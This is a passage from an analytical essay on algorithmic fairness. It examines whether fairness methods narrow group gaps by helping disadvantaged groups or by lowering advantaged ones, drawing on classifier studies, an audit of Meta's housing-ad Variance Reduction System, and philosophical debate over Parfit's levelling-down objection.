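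The average shifts were modest. Without any method, the positive rate averaged 48.9% in the advantaged group and 34.8% in the disadvantaged group. Reweighting lowered the advantaged group's rate to 44.6% and raised the disadvantaged group's to 38.5%, so the two changes contributed about equally to narrowing the gap. Adversarial training lowered the advantaged group's rate to 46.2% and raised the disadvantaged group's to 35.4%, so about four-fifths of the narrowing came from the advantaged group's loss.

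"Zero-sum", Chen and colleagues' term for the overall pattern, is too strong if it means that one group's gain equals the other's loss. The tasks did not fix the number of positive decisions, and MirrorFair, which they regard as the best available method, raised the overall positive rate by 2.3 points on average. The totals also don't show that gains and losses always occurred together. With 133 falls and 164 rises among 256 comparisons, both must have occurred in at least 41, but not necessarily in more. Better evidence for a link is that the comparisons where the gap shrank most also tended to have the largest losses for the advantaged group and the largest gains for the disadvantaged group.

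The other 12 tasks combine two attributes, such as sex and race, to make four groups. One method can't handle that, so 84 comparisons remain. The most advantaged group's positive rate fell in 41 of them and rose in 15, while the least advantaged group's rose in 57 and fell in 4. The second most advantaged group's rate rose in 23 and fell in 25. Maheshwari and colleagues had found little benefit for the worst-off group when they combined attributes, so the results for tables and images differ here too.

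### Why the two sets of results differ

Chen and colleagues favour an explanation that fits the one from Zietlow and colleagues. With the methods applied, the models Chen and colleagues tested still misclassified an average of 9% of the training records, so a correction made during training had errors it could act on. On the training records, the advantaged group's positive rate fell in 144 of 256 comparisons and the disadvantaged group's rose in 169, and these changes largely carried over to new records.

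This is plausible but untested, since it rests on comparing separate studies that differ in many other ways. Training models of increasing size on the same records would test it more directly.

Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. Zietlow and colleagues put accuracy first, whereas Chen and colleagues looked at positive rates and recall, which go up when a model approves more people, rightly or wrongly. The disadvantaged group's false positive rate rose in 156 of the 256 tabular comparisons and fell in only 7. If every false positive counts as an error, the disadvantaged group usually got worse on that measure. Chen and colleagues treat the extra approvals as a benefit because a positive decision is the favourable one in their tasks. A false positive has no such benefit when the task is to detect whether someone is smiling.

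The two studies still differ on recall, which both measured. Four of the seven image methods lowered recall by two points or more in the lower-performing group. On tabular data, recall fell significantly for the disadvantaged group in 11 of 256 comparisons (about 4%). The finding that fairness methods make everyone worse off therefore doesn't apply to the tables of records that lenders and employers use.

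### Sparing the advantaged group

Since the methods mostly helped the disadvantaged group, Chen and colleagues tried applying one of them, MirrorFair, to that group only. MirrorFair trains one model on the original records and another on a counterfactual version of them, then combines their predictions. In their variant, people in the disadvantaged group get MirrorFair's decision and everyone else gets the original model's.

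Compared with ordinary MirrorFair on the 32 single-attribute tasks, the variant gave the advantaged group a higher positive rate in 19 and a lower one in 1. The disadvantaged group's rate was statistically unchanged in 31. Accuracy was no different in 28 tasks, better in 2 and worse in 2. Precision, the share of positive decisions that are correct, was worse in 6 tasks and better in none. The variant added few approvals beyond those of ordinary MirrorFair, raising the overall positive rate by 3.3 points instead of 2.3.

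So the advantaged group's losses under MirrorFair brought the disadvantaged group almost no benefit. They mainly narrowed the gap in positive rates, which was larger under the variant in 16 tasks and smaller in only 1. A developer who chose the version with the smaller gap would therefore usually pick the one that takes approvals away from the advantaged group. The results were similar on the 12 tasks with two attributes, where the researchers applied MirrorFair only to the two less advantaged groups.

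The variant levels up only part of the way. The researchers also tried leveling up fully by giving the disadvantaged group its own threshold, set so that its positive rate matched the advantaged group's unchanged rate, as in the lender's first solution, where B rises to A's 60%. This method left a smaller gap in positive rates than MirrorFair in 19 tasks, but it was less accurate in 24 and had a larger recall gap in 21. Chen and colleagues rejected it as impractical because of the lost accuracy.

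Image classifiers need a different approach because their problem is poor performance on new pictures. Zietlow and colleagues blended similar faces to create more training images. This raised the lower group's accuracy from 90.1% to 90.4% and left the higher group's almost unchanged. But the lower group's recall fell by 1.6 points and the recall gap grew from 12.5 to 14.3 points, so whether this counts as levelling up depends on the measure.

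A harder test split each sex by whether the person actually had the feature, and added the new pictures to whichever of the four resulting groups had the lowest accuracy. With 160,000 training images, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, so accuracy must have fallen for at least one of the other groups.

### What the gap leaves out

Zietlow and colleagues note that most papers proposing a fairness method report its overall accuracy and the remaining gap. Those two numbers can make a method that harms both groups seem more effective than one that helps both. In their results, the squared penalty cut the recall gap by 8.8 points and lowered accuracy by 1.4, while separate outputs cut the gap by 5.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.6. But the penalty lowered recall by 18 points for the advantaged group and 9 for the disadvantaged group,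 whereas separate outputs raised it by 3 and 9.

Mittelstadt and colleagues make the same complaint about the usual reports on fairness methods. Overall accuracy is even less informative when there are many groups, because the best-off and worst-off groups may be so small that harm to both barely changes the average.

Maheshwari and colleagues found the same weakness in differential fairness, a common measure for several attributes. It is the logarithm of the best group's rate divided by the worst group's, and lower scores count as fairer. A model with recall of 60% in its best group and 50% in its worst scores 0.18, while a model with 95% and 65% scores 0.38. The first model therefore counts as fairer, even though the second is better for both groups. FairGrad's score on CelebA improved from 0.36 to 0.34 even though false positives became more common in both groups.

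As a replacement, Maheshwari and colleagues propose a weighted average of the worst group's error rate and a term that compares the groups. The idea is sensible, but the comparison term penalizes equal error rates. A lower total is supposed to mean a fairer model, yet the term is the best group's error rate divided by the worst group's, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when the two are equal. The term is 0.22 for the unconstrained CelebA model and 0.36 for FairGrad, so FairGrad's total is worse partly because its groups' error rates are closer together.

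### Meta's housing advertisements

In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department by agreeing to change how it distributes housing advertisements. An advertiser chooses a target audience, and Meta's software then decides who in that audience sees the ad. Earlier studies had shown that this second step could favour one race or sex even when the advertiser targeted everyone equally.

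Meta's answer was the Variance Reduction System. As *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* describes it, the system compares two shares for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ads of any kind that Meta showed to the target audience over the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is its share of the impressions, or showings, of this particular ad. The system then calculates

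variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |

This variance is the fraction of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the groups' shares of impressions to match their eligible ratios. It is different from variance in statistics. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50% and an ad gets 40% of its impressions from men and 60% from women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%.

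The settlement requires the variance by sex to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and the variance by race to be no more than 10% for 81% of them. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and postcode.

The formula contains only shares, so, like demographic parity, it doesn't specify whether to raise one group or lower the other. Suppose the ad above reached its 10% variance with 400 impressions among men and 600 among women. Showing it either 200 more times to men or 200 fewer times to women would bring the variance to zero.

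The system changes these shares through the auctions that Meta holds for each opportunity to show an ad. The ad with the highest total value wins, where

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

The system multiplies the bid by a factor that raises or lowers it. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 2, a response chance of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.02, for a total value of 0.12. Multiplying the bid by 1.5 raises the total to 0.17, so the ad now beats a rival at 0.15. Halving the bid instead lowers the total to 0.07, so the ad loses to a rival at 0.10. For each user, a model decides whether to raise or lower the bid, using a numerical summary of that user and the latest variance measurement. It doesn't receive the user's race or sex directly. The increases and decreases don't have to balance, and advertisers never see the adjustments.

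### Thirty-six paired advertisements

To measure the effect from outside, the audit's researchers bought ads in pairs. Both ads in a pair had the same content, had a $20 budget and ran for 24 hours, but the researchers declared only one to be a housing ad, which switched the system on. They used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service instead of real housing ads, because Meta may reject a housing ad that the advertiser doesn't declare. They tested each of the six by race and by sex, with three different audiences, which made 36 pairs.

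The system met the settlement's requirements. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system, but below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 with it. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads.

But the ads with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost the advertiser 12.02% more. These are nearly the same finding, because reaching 9.82% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%.

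The researchers looked more closely at the hair-product ad, which they expected Meta's software to show mainly to Black women. In four of the ad's six comparisons, both groups saw less of it with the system on. In a fifth, one group's exposure fell substantially without a matching gain for the other. Black users and women were the advantaged groups here because they saw more of the ad to begin with, so closing the gap reduced exposure for people whom anti-discrimination rules usually protect. The system applies the same correction to housing ads, where losing exposure matters more.

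Those six comparisons are weak evidence because they concern one ad that offers no housing, job or loan. Three of the four cases of levelling down are comparisons by sex, and the researchers miscalculated the figures for men in the published paper. They have since corrected the figures and say their conclusions stand. The finding on average reach is firmer because it covers all 36 pairs.

The design has other limits:

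- Meta doesn't publish the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that had the system switched on. This makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been. The estimates do roughly match the share of each group that Meta managed to link to real accounts, which makes a large error less likely.
- The two copies of an ad went to different random audiences, to stop them from bidding against each other. They may therefore have faced different competition from other advertisers.
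- All the audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, and the researchers inferred race from where the ad appeared.
- The comparison assumes that declaring an ad as housing changes nothing except whether the system applies.

Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it had weaker effects. The hair-product ad got 43–44% of its impressions from Black users when it was declared as a housing ad, 55–60% when it was declared as a job or credit ad, and 60–65% with the system off.

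The settlement's terms also let Meta meet the targets in other ways without widening access. The targets count impressions, not people, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced by sex. They also give every ad equal weight, whatever its size, so Meta could use the 81% target for race to exempt the largest 19% of ads. The researchers examined about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data, and calculated that this would leave 78.9% of all impressions outside the system, compared with 19% if Meta exempted ads at random.

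### Splitting the budget

The audit also tested a simpler way to balance an audience, by splitting the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The researchers compared the combined result with a single $20 ad with Meta's system switched on. In most of 36 further comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost for each.

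This suggests that much of the lost reach came from how Meta built its system, and that balance needn't reduce reach so much. Advertisers would struggle to copy the approach, since they often don't know the race or sex of their audience and the number of campaigns multiplies with each added attribute. Meta could split the campaigns for them, using the estimates it already makes. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach than others. The comparison was with Meta's system rather than with an ordinary ad, so it doesn't show that every group would get more impressions than with no correction.

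## Why the choice of direction is a moral decision

A lender that has to equalise its approval rates can approve 120 more people in group B, refuse 180 more in group A, or bring both groups to 48%. Picking one of these may look like an engineering detail, but a short argument concludes that it is a moral decision:

1. Many different outcomes satisfy the parity measure equally well.
2. Those outcomes help and harm different people.
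3. Something other than the measure must therefore choose among them.
4. Whatever makes that choice ranks those people's interests.

Experiments by Krco and colleagues support the first two steps with real data. They applied five methods for demographic parity to each of five datasets and tuned them to reach similar accuracy and parity. On the Adult census data, one method predicted a high income for about 17% of both men and women. Another predicted it for about 9% of each, reaching parity by lowering the men's rate until it matched the women's.

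The methods also affected different individuals, so choosing a direction determines which group gains but not which of its members do. On each dataset, fewer than 9% of the people whose decision was changed by at least one method had it changed by all of them. A single method could also change different people's decisions from run to run. The algorithm from Fairlearn's example code changed 19% of decisions on the Adult data in an average run, but only 0.06% of people got a changed decision in all ten runs. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that optimising only for group fairness and accuracy can make equally good models disagree more about the same individuals.

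Letting a default setting or a random number determine the direction still ranks people's interests. Neither involves a judgement about those interests, so the word "ranks" may seem odd, but it describes the effect of the choice, whether or not anyone intended it. Somebody allowed that outcome when others were available, and the result treats one group's loss as acceptable.

### FairPOT's reversal test

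*FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing the third step directly. Its method adjusts the scores of a finished model. It leaves the advantaged group's scores unchanged and shifts the highest scores in the disadvantaged group to match the advantaged group's distribution. A setting controls what share of the disadvantaged group's scores it shifts, from none to all.

The researchers then reversed the method, shifting the advantaged group's scores towards the disadvantaged group's. They tested this on four datasets, covering simulated people, bank customers, criminal defendants and patients who might have autism, and found negligible differences in the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Because the results favoured neither direction, they kept to the convention of adjusting the disadvantaged group's scores, which they say fits the field's emphasis on reducing harm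 to disadvantaged people.

FairPOT's fairness measure is based on ranking, not positive rates. It considers how often a randomly chosen person who has the target property in one group scores higher than a randomly chosen person who lacks it in the other, and compares that with the result when the groups swap roles. The accuracy measure, AUC, also depends only on ranking.

For example, a clinic might score four boys at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and four girls at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and follow up anyone above 0.5, which means two boys. If it raises the girls' scores to match the boys', it follows up two boys and two girls. If it lowers the boys' scores to match the girls', it follows up nobody. The eight children are ranked the same way in both cases, so any measure of ranking gives the same result. The negligible difference is therefore almost mathematically certain when all the scores shift,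 and the experiment is most informative about partial shifts.

If the clinic instead follows up the four highest-ranked children, it sees two boys and two girls whether it raises one group's scores or lowers the other's. The direction changes who gets help only when the decision depends on the score itself rather than on rank, as with a fixed threshold. For positive rates, the lender's three solutions are better evidence than the clinic example.

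The convention can also backfire. Liu and colleagues call a group disadvantaged if the model ranks its members less well, whether or not high scores are good for them. In the data on defendants, that group is women, who tend to have lower risk scores than men. Matching their scores to men's would generally raise their predicted risk of reoffending, which could hurt them in court.

### Leaving the choice to accuracy

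When the possible outcomes differ in accuracy, a developer can choose the most accurate one, which usually means both raising the disadvantaged group and lowering the advantaged group. This choice still involves a moral judgment about whose losses matter and by how much, because accuracy counts every error equally, whoever it harms. A wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant, while a default costs the lender money and may ruin the borrower's credit record.

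Small changes in that weight can reverse the answer. In the earlier example of a ten-point gap, everyone started with a threshold of 0.50, and moving it to 0.54 for group A and 0.44 for group B was best for accuracy. The table shows which way of reaching parity has the smallest loss at each of three weights.

| One wrong refusal counts as | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Change from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
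| 0.79 wrong approvals | 0.60 | 0.50 | Only A falls |
| 1 wrong approval | 0.54 | 0.44 | Both move |
| 1.17 wrong approvals | 0.50 | 0.40 | Only B rises |

These figures follow from the rule that the average of the two thresholds, weighted by group size, must equal the break-even probability. At a price of 1.17, the break-even probability is 1/2.17, or 0.46, and the weighted average is also 0.46 (0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.40).

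However, a lender that used this price from the start would have approved everyone above 0.46 before it had to satisfy parity, and group A still loses loans compared with that policy. Whether group A has been spared therefore depends on both the starting point and the price, and accuracy doesn't determine either.

In cancer screening, accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, so a classifier can score well and still be useless to every patient who has the disease. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that if fewer than 1% of people have a certain cancer, a classifier that never predicts it is more than 99% accurate.

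### Putting the true costs into the objective

A more ambitious designer could drop the parity term and write the benefits and harms of each decision into the objective. Corbett-Davies and colleagues did something like this when they weighed the crimes that detention prevents against the burdens it imposes, before adding any fairness requirement. The designer then no longer has to choose how to close a gap, because the objective doesn't include one.

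This is a reasonable case against penalising gaps, but the designer still has to make moral judgements to choose the numbers. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, observes that most work in the field assumes everyone values an outcome in the same way. He thinks that may be a safe assumption for a refused loan, but less so for personalised recommendations, where people disagree about which result is best. The harm an error does also depends on the setting. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of facial recognition. A false match by police looking for wanted people can lead to an unjustified arrest, while a missed match in a system that monitors visa conditions can make someone appear to have broken them and lead to deportation.

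After assigning a value to each outcome, the designer must also decide how to combine those values. If the designer simply adds them, a gain in group B cancels an equal loss in group A. Someone who gives priority to the worse-off would weight the gain more heavily, and someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would count the gap as a harm, which brings back the parity term.

Some harms may not come from any single decision. Binns discusses airport security, where a society might want equal search rates for the sake of solidarity even if the groups differ in risk. Leaving out the parity term means giving such considerations no weight of their own, which may be correct but is a moral position.

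### Leaving the choice to the law or the client

Developers can also say, sometimes correctly, that a statute, a regulator or a client has already made the decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that a law requiring strict equality and nothing else could justify levelling down. But in that case the lawmakers have made the moral judgement, and the developer is carrying it out.

Often the rule-maker has not chosen a direction. Meta's settlement over housing ads, for example, specified the measure but set no minimum for how many people saw the ads. Meta's design determined the direction. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, the outside firm that checks compliance recalculates the variance from figures that Meta supplies and compares the results with the targets. The firm receives no data on costs, and the figures don't show how many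 people an ad would have reached without the system. A report can therefore correctly confirm compliance without showing whether anyone gained. The study recommends that future regulation address levelling down explicitly.

A client's instructions can also leave out the losses of the people affected. A bank that asks for demographic parity "at the lowest cost" is telling the developer to count only the bank's losses, so the developer will treat the applicants' losses as zero unless someone objects.

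### Parity as a check for structural injustice

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, think that treating a parity measure as a goal, as the argument so far does, misunderstands what such measures are for. A theory of just distribution concerns what each individual should get, and might hold that everyone should have enough. No real system fully achieves such an ideal, so some people will get less than they should. In their view, parity measures check whether those shortfalls fall mainly on one group, a pattern they call structural injustice.

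In one example, every student in a class deserves a B, but a biased teacher gives a C to everyone in a small group. Because the group is small, grades hardly vary across the class, so a check on individuals could miss the problem. Comparing the groups' average grades reveals it. In another example, a bank clerk decides loans by tossing a coin. The groups' approval rates are about equal, but the decisions are still unjust if loans should depend on ability to repay.

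This is a good account of parity as a diagnostic, and a developer who accepts it can use the measure without believing that only equality matters. In a hospital, a gap in cancer recall might arise because most of the training data came from white patients, because Black patients' records are less complete, or because a medical device works less well on darker skin, and each cause needs a different fix. Binns similarly argues that judging a disparity requires knowing the history that produced it.

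Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that training a system to enforce equality between groups still risks levelling down. They also say that reducing structural injustice can conflict with the chosen theory of distribution, and that how to balance the two is a moral question. One option they suggest is to choose, from the models that satisfy parity, the one that best fulfils the theory.

Suppose the lender does this with its three solutions, using approval rates as a rough stand-in for welfare. If it wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible, it chooses 60% for both groups. If it thinks at least half of each group should get a loan, it rejects both 48% and 30%. If it cares only about equality, it has no reason to prefer any of the three. Which solutions the lender accepts depends on its view of justice, consistent with the original argument.

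### Strict egalitarianism by default

Strict egalitarianism is the view that justice consists of equality alone, so an equal outcome is better than an unequal one however badly everyone fares. Mittelstadt and colleagues accuse researchers in algorithmic fairness of "strict egalitarianism by default", meaning that the researchers adopted this view without choosing it. Researchers measured fairness as a gap between groups because gaps are easy to calculate, and they could correct only what they had measured. They left out welfare and the severity of harm because these are harder to quantify.

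Mittelstadt and colleagues base the charge on how researchers justify their methods. Researchers may defend their choice of measure, often with a loose reference to some theory of equality, but they rarely defend how their method satisfies that measure. One exception is a 2021 paper by Kuppler and colleagues, who saw no obvious reason why some people should deserve more prediction errors than others. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that this overlooks the harm of making predictions worse for a group that already has good ones.

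The default is better described as equality plus accuracy, with no separate weight on how well either group does, than as "strict egalitarianism". A strict egalitarian would be indifferent between approving 60% of both groups and approving 30% of both, but a developer who also maximises accuracy usually is not. The default is also less unified than the label suggests, since Binns finds that researchers use "fairness" as a placeholder for several different egalitarian ideas.

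The "by default" part of the charge is stronger. The usual reports on fairness methods don't show whether a gap was closed by raising the disadvantaged group or lowering the advantaged one, so researchers never have to defend the choice.

### What technical facts can settle

Whether lowering the advantaged group is morally defensible depends heavily on whether limited resources require it. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates lowering that limited resources require from lowering that the fairness method causes. A lender with money for only 480 loans has to refuse someone in group A for each loan it adds in group B, but a lender with money to spare does not. Only someone who knows the lender's finances can tell which case applies.

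Experiments can also test a proposed justification. For example, the results from Chen and colleagues' variant of MirrorFair are evidence against any claim that the advantaged group had to lose for the disadvantaged group to gain. Sometimes one option is better for everybody, as splitting an advertising budget was in most of the comparisons with Meta's system. Choosing that option still assumes that it is good to help some people when nobody loses, which is a moral premise, though few people would dispute it.

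Facts do less to settle the choice when there is a real trade-off. A hospital can raise recall for Black patients by flagging more of the uncertain cases, but the more it flags, the more false alarms it produces. Mittelstadt and colleagues say there is "no objective tipping point between recall and accuracy". An engineer can tell the hospital how many false alarms come with each extra detected cancer, but not what number is acceptable.

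### What a developer would have to justify, and to whom

A developer who wants to defend a direction would need to state at least:

- each group's rates before and after, and how many people gained and lost
- which other outcomes were possible, including any that left a larger gap but did less harm
- what each kind of error costs, and who pays
- whether one group's losses made the other's gains possible
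- what purpose equality serves in this case.

Krco and colleagues propose a similar set of questions and add one about whether the corrected model remains unfair to smaller groups within the population. They stress that the questions have no single correct answer and that the aim is to make the process visible.

It is harder to say who should judge the developer's answers. Developers know the options best, but that gives them no authority to trade one group's loans for another's. Their clients are accountable for the decisions, but often profit from the cheapest solution. Applicants live with the results, but those in A and B may want opposite things. Hertweck and colleagues consider it unreasonable to impose a fairness requirement that worsens every group's prospects, especially if the groups themselves reject it. That supports something like a veto when every group loses, but it doesn't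 resolve conflicts in which one group gains.

Stakeholders who are consulted about fairness may never be asked whether to close a gap by raising one group or lowering the other. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* notes that existing moral frameworks give stakeholders a limited set of fairness definitions to choose from. If the options are demographic parity and equal opportunity, they can choose what to equalise but not which way to equalise it.

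Where groups' interests conflict and the stakes are high, a legislature or regulator has the best claim to decide, because it is accountable to both groups. It can decide only if developers show it the alternatives, with separate figures for each group, before picking a model.

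## The case against lowering the advantaged group

Suppose the lender closes its gap by cutting group A's approval rate from 60% to 30% and leaving group B's at 30%. It refuses 180 more people and helps nobody. Almost everyone would call this change bad overall, but philosophers disagree about whether it is good in any way. Their disagreement also matters for fairness methods that lower one group and raise the other, as most do, because part of the first group's loss can help nobody.

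### An objection to valuing equality for its own sake

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, gave the levelling-down objection its name. He aimed it at telic egalitarians, who think that inequality makes an outcome worse in itself, whether or not it also causes envy, dependence or other harm. The objection sets this belief against a strong intuition:

1. It is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others.
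2. Removing something that is bad in itself makes an outcome better in at least one respect, whatever the means.
3. A change can remove an inequality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.
4. Such a change therefore makes the outcome better in at least one respect.
5. But such a change does not make the outcome better in any respect.

The last two statements contradict each other, so anyone who sees nothing good in a change that harms some people and helps no one has to stop believing that inequality is bad in itself.

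If half of a population were blind, blinding everyone else would end the inequality without helping those who were already blind. Telic egalitarians have to regard that as an improvement in one respect. Saying that it would still be monstrous on balance doesn't answer the objection, which is that nothing about it would be good. Parfit (2012) later rejected this defence, arguing that a moral theory can reach the right overall verdict and still deserve rejection for making implausible claims about which facts make an outcome better.

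Many people see nothing good in a pure loss because they accept a more general claim, the person-affecting claim, that one outcome cannot be better than another in any respect if it is better for nobody. This claim supports the objection only if we also assume that having less than others is not in itself bad for the person who has less. Parfit defends that assumption by imagining better-off people whom he has never heard of and who have no effect on him. He would gain if he were as well off as they are, but not if they became as badly off as he is.

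However, he doesn't base his case on the person-affecting claim, because he thinks it has less force than the objection itself and can't strengthen that objection. He concludes that the objection has great force but isn't decisive.

### How theories of distribution judge a pure loss

Theories of distribution differ over what makes one pattern of benefits better than another. Suppose two people have welfare of 200 and 100, and the first person's welfare falls to 100 while the second's does not change.

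| Theory | What counts | Verdict on the fall from 200 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarianism | Equality alone | Better |
| Pluralist egalitarianism | Equality and welfare | Better in one respect, and usually worse overall |
| Prioritarianism | Welfare, with more weight on benefits to people who are worse off | Worse, and better in no respect |
| Sufficientarianism | Whether everyone has enough | Worse if "enough" lies between 100 and 200; no worse if 100 is enough |

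Pluralists disagree about how much weight equality deserves. Moderates, as Parfit calls them, think the lost welfare always outweighs the gain in equality when equalizing benefits nobody. Strong egalitarians think the gain in equality can sometimes matter more even then. Moderates can still give weight to equality when it benefits some people. For example, they can prefer a world where everyone is at 100 to one where half are at 70 and half at 200, accepting much lower average welfare to keep half the people from falling to 70.

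Prioritarians, like egalitarians, favour helping the worse off, but they look at how badly off a person is rather than how she compares with others. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain struggle to breathe, and would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down.

Prioritarians can score an outcome by adding up a function of each person's welfare that always rises, but more slowly at higher levels. If the function is the square root, the original outcome, with one person at 200 and the other at 100, scores √200 + √100, or about 24.1. Levelling down to 100 each reduces the score to 20. Any function of this kind ranks the levelled-down outcome lower, because one person's term falls and the other's doesn't change, so prioritarians reject every pure loss. Moving both people to 150 scores about 24.5, so a prioritarian who uses the square root would approve of that transfer.

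Sufficientarians have a weaker objection to lowering the advantaged person. If both people still have enough afterward, sufficiency gives no reason to object, and a sufficientarian who does object must also care about welfare above the threshold for having enough. But no sufficientarian has a reason to want the change.

In the table, only strict egalitarians must prefer the pure loss overall. Fairness methods usually combine equality with accuracy, which isn't pluralism in this sense because it has no term for the applicants' welfare.

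### Replies from defenders of equality

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that the objection gets much of its force from the person-affecting claim that one outcome cannot be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. He calls this claim "the Slogan" and looks for counterexamples to it.

One counterexample to the Slogan concerns future people. A generation can use up its resources and have children now, or conserve them and have children a few years later who will live better. The children born under the wasteful policy can't complain that it made them worse off, because waiting would have produced different children instead. Most people still think the wasteful policy is worse. But a defender of the Slogan can restrict it to choices that don't affect who is born, and a lender's choice of threshold is normally one of those.

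His other main case compares two afterlives containing the same people. In the first, saints fare better than sinners. In the second, nobody fares worse than in the first, but the sinners fare best. Many people think the change is bad in some way, even though it is bad for nobody. If they are right, justice can matter apart from its effects on anyone's welfare, and perhaps equality can too. Parfit calls this Temkin's best example, but thinks the comparison between saints and sinners comes too close to assuming that inequality is bad. He asks instead whether it is bad if murderers go unpunished when punishing them would help no one. Anyone who thinks it is bad has also rejected the person-affecting claim.

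A defender of the Slogan might answer that injustice is always bad for somebody, even if that person never notices it. Temkin points out that egalitarians can then say the same about inequality, so the Slogan is no longer an objection to their view.

His reply weakens the general premise, but it is less persuasive to anyone who simply finds it incredible that blinding people could be good in any respect, because that intuition doesn't depend on a general premise. Temkin accepts the uncomfortable conclusion. He thinks undeserved inequality is unfair and that unfairness is always bad to some extent, but he also treats equality as one ideal among several and doesn't want to blind anyone. The dispute therefore matters less to the lender than it first seems. Even if Temkin is right, the lender has only a reason to narrow the gap, which other reasons can outweigh.

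Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen, whose work Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss, deny that a belief in equality supports levelling down. On their "common good" conception, properly understanding equality means preferring outcomes in which everyone is better off to outcomes in which everyone is worse off. To define the ideal, they take the available outcome with the highest average welfare and imagine its total welfare shared equally. The further an outcome is from this ideal, the more unjust they consider it.

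If the lender's choices gave two people either 200 and 100 or 100 and 100, the ideal would be 150 each. Levelling down from 200 to 100 moves the first person from 50 above the ideal to 50 below it, so the distances add up to 100 in both cases and a simple sum can't rank the two outcomes. Christiano and Braynen therefore use a rule for measuring distance that counts an outcome as less unjust whenever it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Critics may suspect that this rule reflects concern for welfare rather than equality, and Mittelstadt and colleagues do classify the view as a combination of the two. Either way, the view doesn't support using a parity gap to measure injustice, because the gap is zero whether the lender approves 60% of both groups or 30% of both.

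Smilansky (2015), by contrast, argues in *Reflections on Equality, Value and Paradox* that ordinary morality often makes some people worse off with no gain to anyone. In an example that looks absurd, his mother, on guard duty at an Israeli kibbutz, once found a man hammering the handles off all the cups because a few had already lost theirs. But if a city asks residents to turn off their air conditioners during a power shortage, and enough people comply to protect the grid, most of us still think that three more people should comply, even though they would be hot and help nobody. In another of his cases, a family on an island can't send food or water to a mainland at war, but it would still seem wrong for them to hold a lavish feast.

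If these judgements are sound, imposing a loss is not always wrong just because it benefits no one. But the air-conditioning case supports the lender less than it seems to, because the city's rule protects everyone, even if one person's compliance makes no difference, while the lender's rule of cutting group A to 30% benefits no applicant.

Smilansky thinks the levelling-down objection remains powerful against egalitarianism, because levelling down for equality's sake destroys things that people value, such as health and happiness. In his everyday cases, levelling down serves some other moral purpose and little is lost. On that view the size of the loss matters a great deal, and a missed cancer is a far larger loss than a cup handle.

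### Missing more cancers to equalise recall

Mittelstadt and colleagues apply the objection to a hypothetical hospital system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. The hospital first flags more of the uncertain cases among Black patients, until raising recall further would reduce accuracy by more than the hospital will accept.

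Black patients' recall may still be lower at that point. The hospital can remove the rest of the gap by changing some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk", which is what an equal-recall requirement rewards. Say that each group contains 100 people who will develop cancer:

| | Cancers caught, white patients | Cancers caught, Black patients | Cancers missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
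| Original system | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| After raising recall for Black patients | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| After lowering recall for white patients | 70 | 70 | 60 |

After the last change, the hospital misses ten more cancers among white patients and catches no more among Black patients. In this example, that cancels the whole reduction in missed cancers the hospital had just achieved.

Lowering recall may not hurt every white patient. A system that flags fewer people usually raises fewer false alarms, and unnecessary treatment can do harm, as Mittelstadt and colleagues note about breast screening. But the hospital should already have weighed false alarms against missed cancers when it decided how many white patients to flag. If it weighed them well, the gap with Black patients doesn't change what is best for white patients, and if it flagged too many, it has a reason to flag fewer regardless of the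 gap.

The example is a clear argument against demands for equality because raising recall for one group doesn't have to lower it for another. Doctors can find a white patient's tumour and still find a Black patient's, provided the hospital has enough scanners and staff to follow up both.

### Is there any moral reason to seek parity?

Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, goes further and argues that parity never gives a moral reason on its own. He tests three kinds of parity on a system that classifies tumours as malignant or benign. Treatment has severe side effects, so a wrong diagnosis in either direction harms the patient.

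| What parity equalises | The case | What closing the gap would take |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with a malignant diagnosis | Tumours are malignant in 50% of majority patients and 20% of minority patients, and the system makes no mistakes | Misdiagnosing patients who now get the right diagnosis |
| Accuracy | It is 99% for majority patients and 95% for minority patients, and nobody can improve the lower figure | Misdiagnosing another 4% of majority patients |
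| Mix of error types | Majority patients get more false alarms and minority patients more missed tumours, but a missed tumour is fatal only for the majority | Replacing some majority patients' false alarms with fatal misses |

In each case, Thomsen sees no reason at all to close the gap. He concludes that the lack of parity can't be what makes an unequal system morally bad.

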